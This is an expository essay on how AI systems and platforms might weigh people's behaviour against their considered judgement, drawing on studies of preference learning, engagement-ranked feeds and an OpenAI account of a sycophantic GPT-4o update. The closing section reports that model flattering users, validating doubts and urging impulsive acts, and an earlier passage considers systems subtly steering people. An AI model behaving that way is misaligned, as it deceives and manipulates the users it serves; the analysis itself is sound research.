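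The experiment can't distinguish these readings, because it scores both sources by how well they match what people chose later. If someone's instructions stated her considered view perfectly but she later chose differently, the instructions would get a low score. This scoring is reasonable for lotteries, where few people have a settled view that conflicts with their choices. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it would be harder to evaluate an agent where present bias or a wish to look good makes what a person says differ from what she chooses, since her true preferences may then be unclear. The video user is such a case. Her 24 late nights would score higher than her Sunday remark simply because she went on staying up.

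We also can't learn much about reflection from these results. A few lines of instructions that someone writes for a small bonus are a stated preference, and a minute's thought doesn't meet the conditions of any theory of ideal reflection.

Ellis and Huang let each subject decide whether an agent should work from their choices or their instructions. Leaving out ties, 56% picked the source that predicted them better, which is not significantly more than half. Most picked the one they expected to predict them better, but they greatly overestimated the difference and were often wrong about its direction. So whichever standard designers prefer, they can't assume that people know which source represents them best. However, a subject may have had a good reason to choose the source that predicted her less well if she wanted the agent to follow her rule rather than predict her lapses.

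When the experimenters gave a model both choices and instructions, it had to settle conflicts between them itself. For Claude, the predictions from the two sources disagreed in 25% of cases, and it followed the instructions in 67% of these. For GPT-5.4, they disagreed in 28% of cases, and it followed the instructions in 49%. Ellis and Huang link this difference to training, since Anthropic uses written principles that give priority to a user's stated goals and OpenAI relies on human ratings. They may be right, but the two models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary their training. Whatever the cause, a designer who gives a language model both kinds of evidence has adopted a policy on whether instructions or choices take priority, and may not know what that policy is until he measures it.

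### Dialogues that help people reflect

People may give better instructions if they have help thinking. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that provides this help through conversation. They start from evidence that people often form their preferences in a new situation instead of recalling existing ones. A participant sees a few varied examples of an agent's behaviour and explains what is good or bad about each. A language model, GPT-3.5, then guesses which features the participant is using and suggests others to consider. The participant responds, and can start again if their view has changed. The system next asks about the example it is least sure of. After the conversation, a language model uses the whole transcript to judge new examples on the participant's behalf.

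In one study, 21 participants decided whether a character that gathers apples among other characters' orchards was behaving "respectfully". In the other, nine participants judged what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The conversations averaged about 16 and 18 minutes, respectively. Participants then labelled 50 scenarios, and Blair and colleagues tested the system on 20 that it had not learned from. They compared it with a version that used examples and explanations but no reflective dialogue.

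The dialogue raised accuracy from 59% to 68% in the orchard study and from 53% to 65% in the car study. The gain in the car study is uncertain because the sample was small, and could plausibly be from 4 to 27 points. Participants disagreed widely about respect. One cared only whether the character stayed in its own quarter of the grid, while three others each used seven different features. A model trained on everybody's labels did no better than chance on respect, so personal models were clearly worth having.

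The dialogue did not always beat plain labelling. With 30 labels from each participant, a small neural network reached 59% for the orchard but 79% for the car, well above the dialogue's 65% from six examples. When people can judge examples easily and don't mind judging many, a designer may learn more from their labels than from their explanations.

The scores are also hard to interpret, because the correct answers were the participants' own labels, given after the conversation. In interviews, several participants said that the system's guesses and suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. A high score could therefore mean that the system had learned what a participant thought, or that the participant had partly adopted the system's suggestions. Both probably happened. Brandt excluded the influence of a prestigious adviser for this reason, and a fluent chatbot that proposes what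 "respect" might depend on is close to being such an adviser.

Labels from before the conversation would show how far each participant's view moved, and labels from a month later would show whether the change lasted. Having each participant talk to two systems that make different suggestions would reveal even more. If the same person ended up with the same view of respect after talking to either system, there would be much better reason to think the view was her own.

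## Rules for acting when behaviour and reflection conflict

Suppose the user talks through her evenings with two different systems and concludes each time that she would rather stop at thirty minutes. Over the next month, she again continues past thirty minutes on 24 of 30 nights. Her considered judgement is now about as trustworthy as a platform could make it, but the app still needs a rule for what to do at minute thirty. The table lists six that a designer might give it.

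| Rule | What the app does at minute thirty |
|---|---|
| Follow behaviour | Plays the next clip |
| Follow reflection | Closes |
| Treat both as noisy evidence of one reward | Does whatever is better on average, given how reliable the designer thinks each source is |
| Act only where the two agree | Asks her, or stops autoplay and leaves the app open |
| Follow her own views about which should win | Closes if she wants her plans to outrank her impulses, and wants it strongly enough |
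| Follow the norms of an assistant's role | Reminds her what she decided and lets her choose |

### Following one source

A designer who follows behaviour must ignore anything a user says against her own choices. The best defence of this rule has more to do with limiting the company's power than with accuracy. A company that follows the rule can't claim to know a user's mind better than she does, and she never has to justify her choices to the system. Anyone with the log of her behaviour can also check whether the company kept to the rule.

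The rule of following behaviour fails when something other than a person's values drives her choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that choices reflect impulse, social pressure and addiction as well as values. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or other people are pushing her. A gambler might ask his bank to block payments to betting sites, then try to place a bet at two in the morning. Both acts are behaviour, so the rule doesn't tell the bank which to follow. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking would let the bank discard one of them, but only after somebody had judged which choice he made in bad conditions for choosing.

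A designer who follows the user's reflection must treat every departure from her considered judgement as a lapse. The case for this rule is that reflection lets her weigh reasons, and an app that enforces her own conclusion helps her govern herself. Huck Finn is the standard example of the rule failing, since following his considered judgement would have meant sending Jim back to slavery. A more ordinary failure occurs because people reflect in general terms, and their conclusions may not fit a particular evening. When the user reflects on Sunday, she has a typical late night in mind. If an old friend visits on Thursday and the app closes while they are laughing at the clips together, it is applying her judgement to an evening she never considered.

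Considered judgements also change, and sometimes neither the old one nor the new one is better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, distinguish learning what you want from changing what you value, as can happen when someone takes up a new way of life. Suppose the user takes up making short films and stays up late studying other people's. In spring she thought evenings spent this way were a waste, but by autumn she thinks they are well spent. She hasn't discovered a new fact, so the autumn judgement doesn't correct the spring one. An app that simply followed her latest view would also have an incentive to influence it. A designer could instead add up the preferences of her past, present and future selves, but would have to decide how much weight to give each.

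### Treating both as evidence

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to use both sources. They treat everything a person does as a noisily rational choice from a set of options, with the same reward function behind all of it. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen to have it stop rather than carry on. Someone who gives it an instruction has chosen those words over others. If the signals are independent once the reward function is fixed, the designer can multiply their probabilities:

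P(all signals | R) = Π [exp(βᵢR(cᵢ)) / Σ exp(βᵢR(c))]

Here cᵢ is the option the person chose in signal i, R(c) is the reward of the outcome that option c leads to, and the sum runs over the options she had. Each signal has its own reliability, βᵢ.

For the video user, the designer can treat her nightly viewing as one signal that continuing is better and her Sunday statements as one signal that stopping is better. Suppose he starts from even odds and thinks that statements point to the better option 80% of the time and behaviour 70% of the time. If stopping is better, the chance of this conflict is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If continuing is better, the chance is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The probability that stopping is better is 0.24/0.38, or 63%. If he raises the reliability of behaviour to 90%, the two chances become 0.08 and 0.18, and the probability that stopping is better falls to 31%.

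A good defence of the rule is that it lets each source correct the other. It can also tell the designer what to ask next, because he can work out which kind of feedback he expects to learn most from. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, this was demonstrations at first and comparisons later. They also note that people's choice of how to give feedback is evidence about what they want. If the user complains every Sunday but has never set the lock in the app's menu, perhaps she doesn't mean the complaint. But if she doesn't know about the lock, a designer who assumes she chose not to use it will misread her.

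The probability alone doesn't determine what the app should do, because one error may be worse than the other. If wrongly keeping her up is three times as bad as wrongly cutting her off, the app should close whenever the probability that stopping is better exceeds 25%, so it should close in the 31% case. Setting that ratio requires another judgement about what matters to her.

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that the signals are independent. If the designer counts each night as a separate signal that is 70% reliable, and each of four Sundays as one that is 80% reliable, the formula gives odds of about 16,000 to one that continuing is better. But if the same weakness affects her every night, the 24 late nights are closer to one piece of evidence than to 24.

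All this assumes that the designer knows the reliabilities. To measure how often her statements are right, he would have to compare them with what is actually better for her, which is what he is trying to find out. He can measure only how often the two sources agree. Suppose they agree in 62% of cases across many similar users, and that either option is equally likely to be better for any given user. Every row of this table fits those data exactly.

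| Reliability of statements | Reliability of behaviour | Agreement | Probability that stopping is better when statements favour it and behaviour doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| 80% | 70% | 62% | 63% |
| 70% | 80% | 62% | 37% |
| 62% | 100% | 62% | 0% |

More users would only make the 62% more precise. A third source can help, but only with a further assumption. Suppose the app also records whether users choose to lock it at noon, and these choices agree with statements 68% of the time and with behaviour 62% of the time. If all three sources err independently, then statements must be right 80% of the time, behaviour 70% and locks 80%, or else each source is wrong that often. Hardly anyone would take the second possibility seriously. But statements and locks may share an error, because people like to appear disciplined in both. Behaviour might then always be right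 and the other two each right only 62% of the time, with the same agreement rates. The designer therefore still has to decide whether statements and locks agree so often because both reflect what people want or because both reflect how people want to look.

Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. The rule is safest when somebody can check the result. For example, the owner of a robot that is learning to walk around a rug can see whether it does. The rule fails altogether if the two sources do not reflect a single reward function.

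### When there may be no preference to find

In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student has to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student knows exactly how much he would contribute to the fight and how much his mother would suffer. He may still find neither option better. Philosophers use the *small-improvement test* to show that the options aren't equal either. If they were, a slight improvement to one should make it better, but the student could learn that he would be slightly more useful in the fight and still have no preference. Wang calls such options *incommensurable*, and a choice between them a hard choice.

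Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, and cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl and by Nielsen and Rigotti as evidence that people have such gaps. An economist may object that gaps expose people to a money pump, but a person can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Suppose she owns A+, a slightly better version of A, and has no preference between B and either of them. Without the rule, a trader could swap her A+ for B, then B for A, and leave her worse off than when she started. With it, she would refuse the second trade because A is worse than the A+ she gave up.

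If the video user's choice is hard in this sense, both sources may point to a preference that she doesn't have. She may simply pick something each night, and on Sunday be sorry about the sleep she gave up because it is a real loss. The earlier calculation left this possibility out. Suppose the designer considers it as likely as stopping being better or continuing being better, and assumes that without a preference each source is equally likely to point either way. With reliabilities of 80% and 70%, the chance of the conflict is 0.24 if stopping is better, 0.14 if continuing is better and 0.25 if she has no preference. Given the conflict, it is now most probable that she has no preference, at 40%, against 38% for stopping and 22% for continuing.

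These figures depend on what the designer assumes about people without a preference, but he can look for evidence. If she has no preference, she should sometimes regret the early nights too, since she also gave something up on those. If she only regrets the late ones, she probably does have a preference, though she may just be embarrassed to complain about early nights. He could also offer her small improvements to each evening, such as ten more minutes of sleep or slightly better clips. If these never change her mind, it is more likely that she has no preference than that she values the evenings equally.

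Most decision-making software cannot represent this answer. Wang explains that a system which adds up weighted objectives always finds a winner or a tie. Some systems instead keep every option that no other option beats on all objectives. But that test also keeps both options when the choice is easy. In Wang's example, it keeps both preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake, because each is better on some objective. Wang rejects, without arguing the point, some philosophers' view that there is always a best option and that hard choices only reflect our ignorance of it.

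People can resolve hard choices by thinking, and come to prefer one option without learning anything new. A system that maximises a single reward may settle the choice before they do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about AI systems that push people towards particular careers before they have formed a preference of their own. When a video app chooses for a single evening, this hardly matters, and the app could choose at random. But over a year, its choices add up to a way of living that the user may never have chosen.

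### Acting only where the two agree

A more cautious designer acts only when behaviour and reflection agree, and otherwise asks her or keeps her options open. He assumes that the app has no authority to settle a conflict between them. This rule suits hard choices better than the others so far, since it doesn't require anyone to have a preference. It also protects her from a designer who is confidently wrong.

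But the app has no neutral choice at minute thirty. If it stops autoplay and leaves the screen open, she has to tap to continue, so on some evenings she will stop when she would otherwise have kept watching. Keeping options open may itself favour stopping, because she can watch the clips tomorrow but can't recover the lost sleep. The argument is weaker when a friend is broadcasting live, since she may not be able to watch that later.

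Asking has a similar problem. A reader of *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* suggests that a system could list every reasonable interpretation of what people want, construct cases where these conflict, and keep asking about them until few interpretations remain. The post's author replies that people give contradictory answers to unfamiliar questions, often without enough time to think. That exchange is about what a powerful AI should do with the distant future, and the video user knows far more about her own evenings than people know about such questions. But her answer still depends on when the app asks, so whoever chooses the time largely determines what she says.

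An algorithm cannot always ask the person what to do. Wang argues that human oversight is not enough in many settings, and a self-driving car, which has to choose a path at every moment, can hardly consult its passenger about each one. Even when behaviour and reflection agree, acting on them can harm the person. Someone with an undiagnosed heart condition may work late every night and sincerely endorse doing so, and an assistant following the rule would help her do it.

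### Letting her own views decide

A designer could avoid choosing between behaviour and reflection by asking the user which of her preferences should take priority. Armstrong's 2019 research agenda sets out an ambitious version of this idea. It starts with *partial preferences*, each of which compares two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rested tomorrow rather than tired. These belong to the mental models people use to think about their options, and each has a weight. The system would collect them with brief hypothetical questions, because a long conversation can create new preferences.

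People also have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their preferences. In Armstrong's scheme, these raise or lower the weights of the preferences they concern, and the system then combines everything into one utility function. A weak wish to be disciplined therefore doesn't automatically override a strong enjoyment. Suppose the user gives another hour of clips a weight of 3 and an hour's sleep a weight of 2, but also wants her late-night impulses to count for less. If that wish is strong enough to halve the weight of the clips, it falls to 1.5 and the app closes. If the wish is weaker and reduces the weight by only a fifth, it falls to 2.4 and the app keeps playing.

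Armstrong presents identifying preferences with parts of people's mental models as a normative assumption, which nobody is forced to accept. It avoids the impossibility result because it does not rely on behaviour alone. The rule's main attraction is that it can give different answers for different people, such as a user who wants help resisting the next clip and another who wants to stop feeling guilty about watching it.

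The rule fails when a person's views about her preferences are the problem. Huck wants his conscience to outweigh his sympathy for Jim. Armstrong's procedure would correct any factual mistakes Huck relies on, then give his sympathy less weight, so it would protect Jim only if that sympathy was strong enough to begin with. Armstrong accepts that the procedure would produce an evil result for an evil person. He also leaves open how to handle preferences about their own weight. For example, a wish to give simple meta-preferences less influence is itself a simple meta-preference, so it applies to itself.

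*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* is sympathetic to the project but makes two main criticisms. First, people reason unreliably about how to combine their preferences, and often propose principles that would be disastrous if a system followed them, so extra rounds of such reasoning make the critic trust the outcome less. Second, the scheme has too many hand-designed parts. Image recognition improved when researchers replaced hand-designed features with large models and more computing power, and the critic expects value learning to go the same way.

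The criticism about people's reliability is the more lasting of the two. A large language model could now do much of the sorting and grouping that Armstrong described, but if the user holds a foolish principle about her own preferences, a better model will just apply it more faithfully. *Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and reports that there may be a cleaner way to combine them. Different ways of combining the same weights can favour different options, so the user's own views may not settle the conflict until somebody has chosen a method.

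### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a system should aim to meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects, rather than to satisfy the user's preferences. What the user does and says is still evidence of how to help her. But the designer commits to a view of what good help is, and the system acts on that view when her preferences are incomplete or conflict.

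On this view, a good general-purpose assistant admits that it may not know what its user wants, and doesn't assume that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. When a choice is hard, it helps her make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It gives weight to the values behind her requests, lets those values develop and doesn't manipulate them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to help her harm them.

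The best argument for this rule is that designers already rely on something like it. Ouyang and colleagues described their chatbot as aligned with the preferences of a group of people, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the raters were judging whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, which are standards for a kind of work. A rater can recognise a helpful answer to a question she would never ask, just as a restaurant inspector can pass a kitchen whose food he dislikes.

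The norms can still conflict. At minute thirty, respecting the user's values may mean closing the app, while respecting her autonomy may mean playing the clip. A reminder is a reasonable compromise on the first night, but on the twentieth she will dismiss it without reading it. Written norms also need interpretation. Edelman and colleagues describe a system told to be helpful and a student who wants the answers to a take-home exam. The system could help him pass by giving the answers or help him learn by refusing, and either could count as following the instruction.

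The role chosen for a system can decide whether it follows behaviour or reflection before anyone writes a norm. If the app is an entertainer, playing another clip is good service. If it is a personal assistant, it should take into account that she has to be up at seven. A company that publishes rules for its assistant has already chosen a role, and a platform that earns money from viewing time has a reason to prefer entertainer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to have a say in the standards, which would help, though users, parents and advertisers may not agree on what a video app is for.

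### Recording why she wants what she wants

All six rules take the conflict between videos and sleep as given. Edelman and colleagues propose richer representations, which they call *thick models of value*, that might change what the conflict is about. A ranking records which things someone prefers, while a thick model also records what she cares about in them and how that relates to her other values. Edelman and colleagues want these models to separate values from cravings and fads, represent shared values, and apply to new situations.

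The Moral Graph Elicitation method defines a value as something a person attends to when making a meaningful choice. A language model interviews people about difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. A survey of preferences might split people into those who want ChatGPT to recommend an abortion and those who don't, and asking them to write down their values might produce slogans. The interview is meant to identify what they would attend to in choosing their words, such as whether a reply is kind or supportive.

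A similar interview with the video user might reveal that she values clips she can laugh about with her sister and can't remember most of the others by morning. The app could then save the clips worth sending to her sister and stop there, and she might give up very little. Neither the 24 nights nor the Sunday remark contains this information. Some conflicts between behaviour and reflection may exist only because the designer described the options too crudely.

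But Edelman and colleagues say the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also needs its own normative assumptions. They compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits the form of what people say but not the content. Still, a grammar of values that accepts only what helps to make a life go well may exclude an hour of pointless clips after a hard day, and the conflict between the user and her app is over whether that hour is a craving or a rest. Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to correct preferences for borrowing such judgements from outside, although their own models also depend on outside judgements, but more openly.

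### Who may overrule whom

Closing an app against the user's wishes, for her own good, is paternalistic. Playing the next clip also favours one of her wishes over another, but she can still close the app, whereas closing it for her removes the option to continue. This is the strongest reason to follow behaviour in the moment, but it applies only if leaving is easy. It does not justify a platform's refusal to let her lock herself out, since that also removes an option.

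It also matters who overrules her. If she sets a lock at noon, she overrules her later self, but if the platform imposes one because it infers from her Sunday remarks that she would want it, the designer overrules her based on his own model. Treating her behaviour and her remarks as noisy evidence gives him a lot of discretion, because he chooses how reliable to assume each one is. A platform that profits from late nights can raise the assumed reliability of behaviour until continuing scores higher than stopping, and nobody could show from the log that it had cheated.

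The person may reject even a careful inference. Armstrong expects that people would almost always say no if a machine told them what they really preferred, partly because a machine had said it. He suggests involving them in working out the answer, but also wonders whether a system might subtly steer them towards it if its designers were confident that it was safe. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rule this out as manipulation. They would be right to, because a person's objection is one of the few signs she can give that the inference is wrong, and a system that talks her out of it removes that sign.

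The case for intervening is therefore much stronger when the user has asked for it in advance. She might ask a video app at noon to lock after thirty minutes of watching that evening. Somebody still has to decide whether she can cancel. If she can release the lock with one tap, it will fail on the nights she wanted it for. If she can't release it at all, she is bound by her earlier decision even when her sister calls in tears and wants to watch something silly together. The app could let her choose the terms at noon, such as a ten-minute wait before the lock opens. She would then decide, before she starts watching, how easily she can override the lock later.

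## Checking the choice in feeds and assistants

Suppose the platform introduces the noon lock, and a month later people spend ten minutes less on the app each evening. The lock may be helping them stop when they want to, or it may be irritating them enough that they go elsewhere. The designer can't tell which from the log, because it records only what people do, and he added the lock because he doubted that their behaviour reflects what they want. To find out whether a deployed system has settled the conflict between behaviour and considered judgement badly, he needs a standard other than the data the system already follows. He could use a survey, a list of values or a written rule, but each rests on its own normative assumption.

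### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan ask what happens when a platform wants to make its users happy but judges their happiness by how long they stay. They compare the platform to a host who refills a bowl of crisps after seeing a guest empty it, while the guest is hoping somebody will take the bowl away.

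Their model divides the user into an impulsive self, system 1, and a deliberative self, system 2. System 2 decides whether to open the app. After each clip, system 1 reacts first. If the clip appeals to system 1, which happens with probability p, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay, taking into account the clips system 1 will make the user watch later.

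System 2 gets a value of v from an average clip and gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each clip there is a probability of 1 − q that it has had enough, and from then on further clips are worth nothing to it. On average, she watches 1/(1 − q) clips before this happens. System 1 may then keep her watching for another p/(1 − p) clips on average, each of which costs her W. Adding the two phases gives

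Clips watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, she doesn't open the app. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The table gives the values of the two formulas for v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Clips watched | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
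| Very moreish | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| As moreish as she will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Even more moreish | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer, not moreish | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

She watches ten clips on each of two of these feeds, and gets a benefit of 10 from one and nothing from the other. A platform that measured only session length would count both as equal improvements on the starting point. If it made the feed steadily more moreish, her sessions would lengthen with every adjustment until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves her with no benefit. This would explain why some of a platform's heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

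Making p as low as possible isn't always best for her, because clips that are hard to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If v rises enough with p, the best feed for her is somewhat hard to stop watching. Long sessions can also be a misleading sign of benefit when she has no impulsive self. Suppose she wants to fix a tap. With short, clear videos (v = 3, q = 0.5), she watches two and gets a benefit of 4. With a rambling series (v = 1.2, q = 0.9), she watches ten and gets a benefit of 2.

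### Signs that a feed is too moreish

The platform can't observe p, q or v directly, but Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to learn about them. One is to survey people after their sessions. If changes to the feed that lengthen sessions also make people less satisfied, the platform should rely less on session length.

Comparing long and short sessions on the same feed is less safe. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, once sessions are long enough, longer ones are better for the user if q is greater than p and worse if p is greater than q. On the very moreish feed in the table, q is greater, and a ten-clip session gives her an average benefit of about 2, while a twenty-clip session gives about 5. A designer who saw this pattern in his surveys might conclude that long sessions were good for her and leave the feed alone, although its moreishness has cut her average benefit from 5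 to 2.

He could also ask people how long they had meant to watch. In the model, people watch p/(1 − p) more clips than they meant to, so someone who meant to watch five and watched eight is on a feed with p = 0.75. This difference is a useful measurement but a bad target, because the platform could reduce it to zero by driving everyone away.

Other signs come from behaviour that system 2 controls. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, the feed is probably becoming more moreish. A platform can also interrupt people with a suggested break, which will often lead those watching only on impulse to leave, while those whose deliberative self is still interested will carry on. Autoplay instead removes a stopping point, so if switching it on makes people watch celebrity gossip for much longer but has far less effect on science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

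Each of these tests assumes that a particular kind of evidence comes from the deliberative self. The video user may open the app by reflex when she gets into bed, in which case she will keep visiting as often even as she benefits less. Someone who leaves at a suggested break may have been enjoying herself but taken the break as a hint that she had watched too much. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that designers need some intuition about how breaks and autoplay affect people, and that they can't get it from the data alone.

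The extra clips count as a pure loss in the benefit column only because the model gives no weight to the impulsive enjoyment that the user's system 1 gets from them. If a designer valued that enjoyment at more than W per clip, the very moreish feed would be better for the user than the starting point, and the same surveys and breaks would no longer be evidence of a problem.

### What engagement ranking amplified on Twitter

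*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) is an audit that compares Twitter's feed in February 2023, before Twitter became X, with what its users said they wanted. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes.

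The team recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered the page and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each participant. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed, so that they could tell whether people saw angry tweets because of the algorithm or because they followed angry accounts. Participants then read both sets in a random order. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. If a tweet was political, they also answered questions about its leaning, its hostility to the other side and how it made them feel about each side.

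The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed on average from the most recent ones. The unit is the standard deviation among the recent tweets, so 0.47 means a shift of about half the usual spread.

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the reader's opponents or allies | +0.24 |
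| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The algorithm made readers happier and angrier, and also slightly sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make them happier and less angry, since platforms want people to come back. Ratings of the tweets by the language model GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, so the participants' own politics probably don't explain the results.

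Milli and colleagues conclude that Twitter's engagement-ranking algorithm does not cater to what users say they want. Their figures support this for political tweets, although users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices across the whole feed. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when it ranks tweets by engagement than when it shows the newest first. But those experiments measured time on the whole feed, so they don't show that people spent more time on the political tweets they said they didn't want.

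### Side effects of ranking by stated preference

The team then simulated a feed that followed people's answers. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant had read as 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't, then kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed was bound to do well on stated preference because they had selected the tweets that way, but they could use it to see what else would change.

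The simulated feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed, and it made readers happier. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. It was less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the two feeds. A platform that adopted this ranking to calm political conflict might therefore give people a more pleasant feed that challenged them less.

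People might dislike hearing from their opponents on impulse but be more open to it on reflection. Agan and colleagues found some support for a similar view on Facebook, where ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for politics, and suggest that people may favour their own political side partly deliberately. Their survey can't settle this, because people may not deliberate much when answering about the fifteenth tweet in a paid questionnaire.

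They also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side. This greatly reduced hostile content without giving people more from their own side. The resulting feed is probably better for a democracy, but the improvement comes from a preference for civility that the designer added without asking participants whether they shared it.

The simulation provides only limited evidence. It could choose from only about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked, while a real platform might find courteous posts from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. The comparison with recent tweets doesn't fully remove the algorithm's influence, because over the years people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

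### Feeds ranked by values that users choose

A platform could ask people what they value and rank their feeds accordingly, instead of asking about every tweet. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tests a method in which users give weights to basic human values and a language model labels the values that each tweet expresses. In the first study, the researchers ranked participants' own Twitter feeds by a single value, and participants could tell the re-ranked feed from their usual engagement feed more often than they would by guessing. The researchers used people's own feeds because people may miss the subtext of tweets from accounts they don't know.

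This necessary first step shows that users can see the value reflected in the ranking, but not that the ranking leaves them better off. A user may recognise that a feed is full of wisdom and still find it unreadable.

The choice of values on offer also matters. *Alexandria* (2025) describes a browser extension that re-ranks a feed while the user browses, using a library of values. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) gives the library's size as 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. In an experiment with 257 people, 44 could use the whole library and the rest were each limited to one of six smaller lists. One list had the six values from Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, and the longest had 32. Participants adjusted their feeds for ten minutes and then said which values they had looked for and not found. In separate interviews, users preferred the full library.

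A longer library of values lets more people say what they care about, but whoever writes it may still leave out pointless fun. Ten minutes is also too short to find out whether the video user would stick with the values she chose, since she might pick wisdom and switch the extension off the next day.

Some experiments on feeds don't use the user's values. *The Ranking Effect* describes how Jia and colleagues re-ranked feeds to reduce partisan hostility and anti-democratic attitudes. A platform may have good reasons to do this, but user satisfaction would be the wrong test, because the aim is also to protect other people.

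A more informative experiment would randomly assign people to a value-ranked feed for several months, let them switch it off, and regularly ask whether they were glad of the time they had spent on it. If most people kept it on and were glad, their behaviour and reflection would agree, and the designer could be fairly confident in the feed. If they switched it off and said they regretted doing so, the two would still conflict.

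### The ChatGPT update that users liked

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that was trained partly on users' feedback. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

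OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that users' feedback probably increased the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

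This can happen without any signal changing. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs data score it 2 points below. If the thumbs data get 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores higher overall by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If they get 40%, it scores lower by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The model therefore learns candour or flattery depending on the weights, and the company can't work out from users' clicks what the weights should be.

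OpenAI presents this explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The account describes no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is good evidence that the data contributed but weaker evidence of how much it contributed.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, but people give it quickly, just after reading the answer. Someone who drafts a furious email to her manager at midnight may give a thumbs-up to a reply that calls the email brave, then regret the rating once she has sent the email. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It had trained on users' immediate judgements, which conflicted with their later ones.

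The tests before release had the same weakness. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used the model. The results were good. If people tend to like flattery, this is expected, because a model that has learned to win approval will also do well on a test of approval. Some of OpenAI's expert testers applied a different standard and felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

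OpenAI already had a written standard that covered sycophancy. Before the update, the news site The Decoder had reported that OpenAI's rules for its models called for "a firm sounding board" instead of a source of endless praise. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. The company promised to add such a test, and to stop a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good.

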